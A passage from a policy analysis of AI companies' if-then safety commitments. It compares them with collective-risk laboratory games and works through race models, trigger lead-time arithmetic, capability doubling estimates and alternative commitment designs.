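| Anthropic, weapons (2025) | At release, before proof of danger | Tests for the next level dropped seven weeks before; security standard narrowed eight days before |
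| OpenAI, biology (2025) | At release, before proof of danger | New version of the framework earlier that year |
| Anthropic, automated research (2026) | Some preparations finished before the threshold | Lower threshold removed in February; higher one clarified in April and July |
| OpenAI, cyberattack (2026) | When OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level | Framework under revision at the time |

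When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it looks most like it did so to meet a deadline. It made the change at the last moment, and its reasons did not rest on any new finding. It could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. Anthropic's decision to remove the self-copying trigger looks more like learning, since the company replaced a guess with a more considered view of the threat and kept a duty to speed up its preparations.

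The end of the commitment to pause has elements of both. Anthropic announced it openly, with detailed reasons, before any model had made the decision unavoidable. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He says he decided against waiting until the last moment because a sudden retreat would have encouraged other companies to abandon their promises. Some of the reasons were also new, such as how long the evidence about a model's danger could stay ambiguous.

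But another reason had existed from the beginning. Karnofsky writes that he had always thought no company could protect its weights from the strongest states if powerful AI arrived soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting that companies would push back on what they could not do and would eventually "figure something out" if time ran short. At least one of the people who designed the commitment therefore left its hardest part for later, hoping that regulation or slower progress would make it easier. The decision in 2026 may well have been reasonable, but it was partly a response to a problem put off since 2023.

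### The limits of a few cases

These cases show that companies sometimes act before they have proof of danger, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2025, and that published commitments do not always last until they apply. But four or five cases are too few to show how often companies are late, especially when most come from one company that faced the same rivals and political climate throughout.

These cases are even weaker evidence of what the commitments caused. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done about jailbreaks without its policy. Karnofsky's opinion is valuable because he saw the work from the inside, but he also helped invent such policies and was responsible for this one. A good test would compare similar companies with and without a commitment, or with triggers set at different levels, as their models approached the same capability. The two decisions on biology come closest,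 but both companies had a policy and both acted, so the comparison cannot show what difference a policy makes.

Differences in disclosure also skew the record. Anthropic publishes its old policies and has reported its own lapses. A company that made vaguer promises or didn't report its mistakes would leave fewer signs of delay, even if it had prepared less. Lovely mentions two reports from April 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and Google DeepMind published a safety report on its leading model after a gap of several weeks. Neither lapse would appear in a count of broken thresholds, but both concern the testing that is meant to show when a threshold is near.

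## How far the laboratory results apply to AI developers

Applying the laboratory results to AI developers means assuming that developers and players face roughly the same problem. That assumption breaks down into five premises:

1. Safety needs a combined effort that has to reach some level.
2. Effort counts the same whether it comes early or late.
3. There is a deadline, and developers can estimate it.
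4. The time it takes to build safeguards limits what a late effort can achieve.
5. Each developer gains by letting others bear the cost.

Of the games' premises, only the limit on late effort applies to AI more or less as stated. The rest hold for only some parts of AI safety. Where they don't hold, the games can make delay look more or less dangerous than it is.

### Whose effort decides the outcome

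An if-then commitment is mostly a promise about a company's own model. Nobody else can install classifiers on Claude or guard OpenAI's weights, so a company that puts this work off is not waiting for another player to do it. It may neglect the work because outsiders would suffer most of the harm, or because of the discouragement that Karnofsky described at Anthropic, and the games provide little evidence about either cause.

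Other parts of AI safety depend on more than one developer:

| Part of AI safety | Whose effort decides the outcome | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a company's own model | That company | None (one player with a deadline) |
| Research that everyone can use | All contributors together | Public goods game, often without a target |
| Society's defences, such as patched software and vaccine stocks | Many contributors together | Threshold public goods game |
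| Restraint among rivals | Enough leading developers to slow the field | Threshold public goods game, or weakest-link game if one developer can race ahead alone |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals | The least careful developer that has such a model | Weakest-link game |

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a level of safety that rises at a steady pace, so it doesn't change if the other firm pauses. In the collective-risk dilemma, by contrast, every player's payment counts toward the group's target.

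A fixed threshold also describes only some of the safety work that AI developers do. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Each fixed amount of safety knowledge halves the danger from later models. If the chance of catastrophe would otherwise be 75%, halving the danger throughout lowers that chance to 50%, and halving it again lowers it to 29%. A lab that stops one step short keeps most of the protection, unlike a group that narrowly misses the threshold in a laboratory game. Security is closer to a threshold, like the levee, because a thief needs only one way in to steal a model's weights.

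### Whether early and late effort count the same

In the standard game, €2 paid in round 1 does as much as €2 paid in round 10, but in Gan's model, early safety research usually does more than later research because it protects every AI model the lab builds afterwards. Gan's model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Its main figures, including the 75% risk, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements.

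In that scenario, a one-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the risk by about three percentage points. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and from about month 16 a pause increases the risk because the lab would run a dangerous model for longer, with little later danger left to prevent.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, likewise finds that a lab should weight its safety research towards the early months. In some models of economic growth, by contrast, societies shift resources towards safety as they get richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions. One of them, that learning depends on the *share* of computing power that goes to safety and not on the amount, is easy to doubt. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a 5% share after 18 months is eight times as much computing power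 as a 5% share at the start, yet the lab learns no faster from it. If the amount mattered, late research would look considerably better.

### The case for waiting

There are serious arguments for doing much of the work later. Safeguards may become cheaper to develop, partly because better AI can do more of the research, and they may be better matched to the risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, points out that some questions may have no good answers until dangerous models exist, such as which weapons AI could help people make and how much it would help. Premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct useful progress. Some early work will also be wasted. For example, Anthropic later decided that models able to copy themselves did not need the safeguards it had first promised.

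Economists also argue that when a cost is irreversible and the payoff uncertain, a firm should usually want more than a barely positive expected profit before it commits, because waiting keeps its options open. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this general argument to firms considering whether to adopt AI.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company 10 to build now or 6 to build in a year, when the company will know whether the threat is real. If there is a 50% chance that it is, waiting costs 3 on average, which is 7 less than building now. If the threat could also arrive during that year and do harm worth 100, waiting is still cheaper on average as long as the chance of this is below 7%. For harm worth 1,000, the limit drops to 0.7%. The case for waiting is therefore strong for moderate harms that are clearly some way off, but weak for catastrophes that might arrive before the safeguard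 is ready.

Gan tests the value of waiting by moving a 12-month pause to different dates. During the pause, the lab switches its capability research to safety. The results depend on whether stronger models make safety research more productive, and on whether early knowledge loses its value as models change:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful by the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
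|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting clearly pays only when both changes happen together, and even then it lowers the risk by just three points.

However, a limit on monthly risk can make waiting necessary. In the last row's scenario, if a regulator capped the hazard at 0.15 per month (roughly a 14% chance of catastrophe each month), only pauses that began between months 13.5 and 15.8 would satisfy the cap. Knowledge from an earlier pause would fade before the most dangerous models arrived, and a later pause would begin after the lab had broken the limit. The lab would have to know its position on this timeline to within about ten weeks, which would be difficult with today's ambiguous tests.

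Karnofsky argues against waiting on the grounds that imperfect early safeguards may be the fastest way to get the missing evidence. Companies can try them, notice problems and revise them, much as they do with products. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* describes a similar middle course, in which a firm pays for a small trial before deciding whether to pay the full cost. The trial teaches the firm something about its own organisation that it would not learn by waiting. This suggests testing cheap versions of a safeguard early and putting off the expensive, irreversible parts. It also suggests not waiting so long that the company can no longer finish in time, since it would then lose the option that waiting was meant to preserve.

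An experiment under way and due to end in June 2027 may show how groups behave when waiting makes contributions cheaper. Liang (2026) registered the experiment, a collective-risk dilemma with 120 groups of four, in *When delaying action becomes attractive*. Each player has £10 and can buy up to two tokens per round for ten rounds. If a group buys fewer than 40 tokens, each member has a 70% chance of losing their remaining money. In half of the groups, a token always costs £0.50. In the others, the price falls from £0.85 in round 1 to £0.40 in round 10.

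In both versions, a group can reach the target for as little as £20. When prices fall, it can do so only if nobody buys anything for five rounds and everyone then buys the maximum. If each member instead buys one token per round, the group spends £25. Because the cheaper plan requires everyone to buy the maximum, one skipped token makes the group fail. Developers who wait for cheaper safeguards could face the same trade-off between saving money and leaving room for mistakes.

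### Deadlines and building time

Developers can slow down to gain time before dangerous models arrive, while players cannot postpone the last round. This is probably the developers' biggest advantage over the players. But a company that slows down alone delays only its own model.

Developers also have much more trouble estimating the deadline than players do. In Gan's scenario, a lab working at full speed needs about 15 months to get halfway from the first milestone to the last, and then only three months to finish. If it expected the second half to take as long as the first, it would think it had five times as much time left as it did. In the most similar experiments, either the deadline was uncertain or a warning came late. Players with an uncertain deadline paid earlier but did not succeed more often.

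Companies that write their own thresholds and schedule their own tests also have ways to delay that no player had.

The limit on late effort is easier to defend. Gan asks how a lab could keep monthly risk under a fixed limit while reaching each level of capability no more than a year late. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so the lab would have to halve the danger almost six times. If it put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so all of them would take about 17 of the 30 months available. That leaves about 13 months of slack, and less in practice, because the lab also has to develop the model.

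If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work would take 34 months, and the lab could not meet both limits no matter when it started. Players in the laboratory games can work out their slack after every round, but nobody knows how productive safety research is, so a developer could run out of slack without noticing.

The limit may loosen with time, because computing power grows while a lab waits, whereas the cap on payments in the standard game never rises. After a year in Gan's model, the lab needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to repeat its original development path, and can use the rest for safety. But extra chips do little for work that depends on people and calendar time, such as laboratory trials or hiring a security team.

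### What a developer gains by leaving safety to others

A free-rider in the laboratory only saves money, but a developer that skimps on safety may also overtake its rivals. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) cites this as a difference between AI races and dilemmas such as climate change. The paper adds that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users, which would give developers a private reason to be careful. That seems right for a faulty product, but less so for a stolen model that helps someone build a weapon.

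Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong the pull of being first would be in the same scenario. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if this lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 8.3% per month. If one rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25%, because all three would slow down equally and their odds wouldn't change.

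In Gan's model, the race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would be best for the labs, development takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which is the kind of free-riding found in the games, but this raises the hurdle by just 0.5 points, while the contest for the prize raises it by 7.5. These figures show how much a threshold game could leave out by having no prize for coming first, but they are not estimates of real companies' motives, because Gan chose the value of *κ* to make the labs race at an assumed speed.

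Theorists disagree about whether fear of a shared disaster can hold back such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it cannot, because the same loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides whether to wait. This argument holds only if a developer's choice does not affect the chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can lower the danger by pausing, and the outcome depends on the size of the danger.

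In that model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. A firm that develops safely moves at a fraction *g* of top speed. When the suitably averaged hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. When it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, careful development is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. Between these two thresholds, careful development and unconditional racing are both equilibria.

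With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between these limits, with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up. The leader does better by slowing down if the rival will then slow down too. If the rival will keep racing, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily and 0.3448 by racing, relative to its initial profits. This middle case is the most like the collective-risk dilemma at high risk, where everyone contributing and nobody contributing are both equilibria.

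*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a developer's interest, even on selfish grounds, because people overestimate the rewards of winning and racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, developers' main problem may be mistaken beliefs about each other, which better information could partly correct.

### Models of AI races with safety commitments

The Anh Han and colleagues have studied AI races with evolutionary models like those described earlier for the collective-risk dilemma. *To regulate or not* (2019) compares developers who always follow safety precautions with others who always ignore them and move faster. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models pairs of developers who can promise each other to act safely and are punished if they break the promise. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours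 in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), such commitments produced high levels of the behaviour best for society under all the conditions modelled.

The simulation result supports voluntary commitments, but only of a kind that AI companies have mostly not made. The simulated developers agree to a penalty in advance, and their promises apply from the start of the race, whereas the demanding part of an if-then commitment takes effect only after a trigger.

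*Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) models something closer to an if-then rule. The risk of loss varies at random from game to game. Some agents always contribute, some never do, and "adaptive" agents spend a little to find out the risk, then contribute only if it is above a cutoff. An adaptive agent with a cutoff of 30% therefore contributes in 70% of games.

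When adaptive agents have a low cutoff, groups are more successful than they would be with only the two fixed types. This advantage shrinks as the cutoff rises, and eventually groups do worse than they would without adaptive agents. But adaptive agents spread most easily with a moderate cutoff, so the rules most likely to survive may not be the ones that best protect groups. The model supports acting at fairly low levels of risk, but its agents contribute as soon as they learn the risk, so it doesn't cover safeguards that take a year to build.

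### Experiments on AI competition

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize. The winner could then lose everything, and the risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

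The two main predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Further analysis, not planned in advance, found that players tended to copy their rival. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

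The effect in the paper's title is less well supported. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely so. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment also had no shared loss, since a player's unsafe choices could not ruin the rival. It therefore provides evidence about rivalry, which the threshold games leave out, but little about contributing to a common defence.

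In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same race in groups of two to five. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to their opponents, and some could recite the rules while losing track of the game. Pham and colleagues warn against treating AI players as replacements for people.

No experiment appears to have tested an if-then commitment in a collective-risk dilemma. In the experiments with a late warning, players had not promised in advance how they would respond. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns as subjects for future experiments.

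### Conditions that could reduce delay

Several features of the AI industry should make developers delay less than players did in the games. The leading developers are few, they know who the others are, and they will deal with each other again. In Gan's race model, the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. Developers can also talk to each other, which seems to have helped groups in the laboratory when the target was known.

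In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and regular meetings on safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although President Trump called it morally binding.

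Regular meetings and audits could help each company check that the others are doing their part. This matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer gap between building an AI model and revealing it makes a safe pace harder to sustain. But the accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan argues that it will not slow the race. Developers may even respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but it falls only to 66% because they speed up.

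Rules with penalties could do more, particularly if they make safeguards a condition of release. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that this could start a "race to the top". If nobody can sell a powerful model without strong safeguards, the first company to finish them gains an advantage, which gives companies a reason to start early. The rule would have to cover all the leading developers, since a company outside it could still get ahead by releasing models with weaker safeguards.

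## Earlier and graduated triggers compared

A trigger is useful only if AI models reach it long enough before the dangerous level to leave time to detect the ability and build the safeguards.

### The lead-time rule

Suppose a company tests its models every three months, needs nine months to build a safeguard, and sees the relevant capability double every four months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguard nine months after that. Capability doubles three times in those twelve months, so the trigger can be no higher than one eighth of the dangerous level. If the danger begins when a model can do tasks that take a human expert 80 hours, the trigger has to be set at 10-hour tasks or lower.

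With *t* months between tests, *b* months of building and a doubling time of *d* months, the highest safe trigger, as a fraction of the dangerous level, is

2^(−(*t* + *b*)/*d*).

Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Lead time (months) | Doublings | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 1/8 |
| Tests every month | 10 | 2.5 | 1/5.7 |
| Tests every 6 months | 15 | 3.75 | 1/13 |
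| Safeguards take 3 months | 6 | 1.5 | 1/2.8 |
| Safeguards take 18 months | 21 | 5.25 | 1/38 |
| Capability doubles every 8 months | 12 | 1.5 | 1/2.8 |
| Capability doubles every 2 months | 12 | 6 | 1/64 |

More frequent tests help only a little here, because testing accounts for just a quarter of the lead time. A change in the doubling time matters much more. If the company sets its trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level and the doubling time then falls to two months, a model reaches the dangerous level six months after passing the trigger. The safeguards may still be six months from completion at that point, and the model could be at eight times the dangerous level when they are ready.

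The rule also assumes that tests give instant results and that progress is smooth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. That delay would lower the trigger in the example only from an eighth to about a ninth. Sudden jumps are a bigger problem. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two April 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. If a new model were more than eight times as capable as the last, it could pass both the trigger and the dangerous level in one step.

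### How fast measured capability grows

Many estimates of the doubling time use METR's "time horizon", the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for software tasks between 2019 and 2025.

Hacking ability has recently grown faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Its estimate three months earlier had been 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a similar acceleration. For a lead time of twelve months, these estimates imply:

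| Estimate | Doubling time (months) | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2019 | 9.8 | 1/2.3 |
| AISI, hacking, as of November 2025 | 8 | 1/2.8 |
| METR, software, 2019–2025 | 7 | 1/3.3 |
| Lyptus Research, hacking since 2024 | 5.7 | 1/4.3 |
| AISI, hacking, as of February 2026 | 4.7 | 1/5.9 |

At the February pace, a company that relied on AISI's November estimate would have had about seven months' warning, five fewer than it needed. AISI adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above even the February trend, though it could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

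Progress inside companies may also be speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. If capability used to double every four months and its growth has sped up in proportion, the highest safe trigger in the example falls from 1/8 to 1/64. Across METR's range, it could be anywhere from 1/15 to 1/512.

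Other evidence suggests that a trigger tied to test tasks could go off too early. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If danger depends on messy real work rather than tidy test tasks, the 33-fold gap, about five doublings, could set off the trigger some 20 months too soon, even if both measures doubled every four months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, which would widen the gap and make the trigger even more premature.

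Measurement error can also use up part of the lead time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on how skilled the human testers were. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings, or almost five of the twelve months in the example. The error matters less if a company defines both the trigger and the danger by the same tests, because some of it cancels out.

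Equal multiples do not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Companies can avoid multiples by using a different scale, such as the index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many tests. The leading score on that index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a twelve-month lead time means a trigger 14 points below the dangerous level.

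Measurement is hardest for the most capable models. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR stressed that such measurements are very noisy, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. These difficulties are a reason to prefer low triggers. In mid-2026 METR considered its results unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not have tested reliably for a dangerous level of 100 hours, but it could have tested for a trigger at one eighth of that, 12.5 hours.

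### How soon anyone can download the capability

A company's safeguards on its own model become less useful once someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards. The main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and developers cannot recall the models.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives averages of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka,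 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, 2026.

These figures depend on which tests are used. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known software flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

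AISI describes the lag between closed and downloadable models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws first. By the lead-time rule, the lag is too short if defenders need twelve months and start only when a closed model reaches the dangerous level, because a downloadable model would arrive five or six months before they finish. To finish in time, they would have to start when closed models were at about 1/2.6 of the dangerous level if the lag is six and a half months, or about 1/4.8 if it is three months.

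*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models have made it pointless to debate limits on who may use the best closed models. That goes too far if defenders make good use of the extra months those limits give them. But fixing a flaw can also help attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

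### An earlier trigger with a safety margin

A company can create a safety margin by setting the trigger at a lower score on the same test, or by watching for an ability that must come before the dangerous one. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes the second method and suggests breaking each dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. These would act as "penultimate redlines". Easy tests, such as questions about biology, already work in a similar way.

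Early triggers produce false alarms, because a model that passes an easy test may not be dangerous. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the stakes. Karnofsky would reserve if-then commitments for threats that could plausibly do more than $10 billion or $100 billion of damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million, and starting late on a real danger would lead to a $10 billion catastrophe half the time. The early trigger then breaks even if one alarm in ten is real, or one in a hundred if the catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage.

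The late-warning experiments give this design some support, because a precise warning raised payments when groups had plenty of slack, and most groups missed the target when they had almost no slack. But none of the experiments varied the timing of the same warning.

A company may also move or remove the trigger as its models approach it, as Anthropic did with its lower threshold for automated research. A few false alarms would make this more tempting. A lower trigger therefore needs protection, such as a rule that changes apply only to future models.

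### Graduated triggers with partial safeguards

Graduated triggers reduce the work wasted on a false alarm. Suppose the nine-month safeguard consists of three consecutive three-month parts. With the other numbers unchanged, their triggers should be set at 1/8, 1/4.8 and 1/2.8 of the dangerous level. The company has to start just as early as with a single trigger, but if AI progress stalls after the first trigger, it has done only a third of the work.

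*Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025), by METR's policy director, describes company policies as a series of escalating "redlines". Many of these policies, according to Painter, draw on RAND's scale of security levels. The lower levels match ordinary commercial practice, the third should keep out criminal hackers, and the highest are meant to resist states. Pistillo's precursory capabilities could serve as the steps in such a series, since they run from harmless basic skills to nearly dangerous ones. Z.ai has applied a similar idea to access. Axios reports that the company initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments.

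Steps give early protection only if part of the safeguard is useful by itself. Classifiers that cover biological weapons are useful even if they don't yet cover chemical ones, but a third of a security system may not be.

In the laboratory, intermediate targets led players to pay earlier, in bursts before each checkpoint, but did not clearly help more groups reach the final target. Companies might similarly hurry to pass each review and then move staff back to products. They might also choose easy first steps, as players did under a ratchet rule. Small steps worked best in the weakest-link experiment, but players there could not leave the work to others.

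Some evidence suggests that a visible series of requirements changes how companies plan. Painter, who advises companies on such policies, has seen them lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that missing safeguards could one day delay their models. This is an informed impression, since Painter has no comparison group.

### Safeguards due by a date

A calendar date avoids the problem of detection. Anthropic's roadmap and the Seoul commitments both used dates, with mixed results.

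The date has to come from a forecast. In the original example, a company whose models are at one eighth of the dangerous level expects to reach that level in a year. If the doubling time turns out to be eight months, the danger is two years away and safeguards built for the forecast date are a year early. If it turns out to be two months, the danger arrives after six months and the safeguards are six months late.

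Forecasts have recently moved by more than that. In August 2026, the most bullish of the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasters gave even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, another forecaster recalls predicting that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored about 12 hours in February, which would have grown to 32 hours by December even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

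Dates also concentrate effort, as the checkpoints did in the laboratory. A late burst of work may be enough to write a document, but a company cannot hire a security team or repeat a year-long laboratory trial in the final month. Setting a date for each stage would help, although a company could still rush each one.

A company can guard against a bad forecast by making safeguards due on a fixed date or at a capability trigger, whichever comes first. The date still applies if the company fails to detect the capability, and the trigger makes the safeguards due sooner if progress is unexpectedly fast.

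### Safeguards due unless the capability can be ruled out

This design puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas an ordinary trigger lets it carry on when test results are ambiguous. Pistillo proposes that companies commit not to develop or release a system further until they have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company whose model had a precursory capability would have to show either that the model lacked the dangerous capability or that other measures kept it under control. Anthropic and OpenAI both used a narrower version of this design for their biology safeguards in 2025.

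Karnofsky suggests using "limit evals" to decide when doubt about a model's safety is serious enough to act on. Developers would define these as the hardest tests anyone could realistically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might not be dangerous, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous and act accordingly.

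The safety margin here is the gap between the highest capability that tests can rule out and the capability that is dangerous, and nobody chooses its size. If tests stop being reliable at 16 hours and the danger begins at 64 hours, the margin is two doublings, or eight months. A company that waited until the tests became unreliable to begin a nine-month safeguard would finish at least a month late, or four months late if it tested every three months. It would have to hold the model back until the safeguard was ready, so the rule still requires early preparation.

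A rule that requires safeguards unless tests rule out a dangerous ability becomes more demanding as models get better at the tests. Painter cites a set of research tasks that METR designed to take human experts eight hours. It took months to create, yet by early 2025 models did about as well on it as people did in their first two hours. If no test can rule anything out, every new model needs every safeguard. That may be right for very dangerous abilities, but a company under commercial pressure might decide that weaker evidence is enough. Painter wants outside experts to check whether developers have found a model's limits, by giving it increasingly hard tasks until it fails.

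No experiment has tested a rule of this kind. Cooperation collapsed in games with a wide range of possible targets, which suggests it is risky to let each developer decide how to respond to doubt. Those games don't show how developers would behave if a rule required them to act when in doubt.

### Short, frequent, reciprocal commitments

Developers could also follow Schelling's advice and promise only a little at a time. For example, each would commit to three months of work, show the others that the work was done, and promise the next three months only if the others had done theirs. The audits under the White House accord and Anthropic's clauses about rivals contain parts of this idea.

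The experimental results are encouraging, but most come from games without a target. In those games, letting players decide more often raised payments, but having them make promises that were binding for five rounds did not. In the real-time experiments, a single player who paid nothing could hold back the whole group.

AI developers also can't see each other's contributions as easily as the players could. They would need audits, and if each audit took three months, they could respond to each other only four times a year. Every missed instalment would also use up lead time. If one company fell behind and the others stopped contributing for three months in response, capability would grow by a factor of about 1.7 while no one contributed.

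Most reciprocal promises need a rule for what happens when others don't keep theirs. Painter describes an early proposal for an escape clause that would let a developer continue if it believed the world was already at serious risk from other AI systems. The developer would have to notify the authorities, call for government action, and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thinks companies still need to spell out these duties. Without them, developers could invoke the clause too easily, because open-weight developers will often reach a given capability within months.

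### Binding minimums for all developers

The last design sets minimum requirements that every developer must meet, whatever its rivals do. Bengio and colleagues proposed legal requirements that tighten automatically as capabilities increase. Pistillo would have standards bodies define the capabilities, so that all companies test for the same thing. But the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard, and capability that doubles every four months would grow 512-fold in that time. Pistillo therefore suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, start with whatever its members can already agree on.

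Alt and colleagues found that a shared minimum helped only when it was binding, which is good experimental support for one part of this design. Gan's model suggests that a rule for all labs would remove most of the reward for racing.

The minimum may be low, though. In the experiment by Alt and colleagues, it depended on what the least ambitious member would accept, and lawmakers who need the industry's agreement face the same limit. A fixed requirement can also burden small firms much more. Painter mentions frontier AI developers with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that the whole team might have to stop all other work to meet the security requirements.

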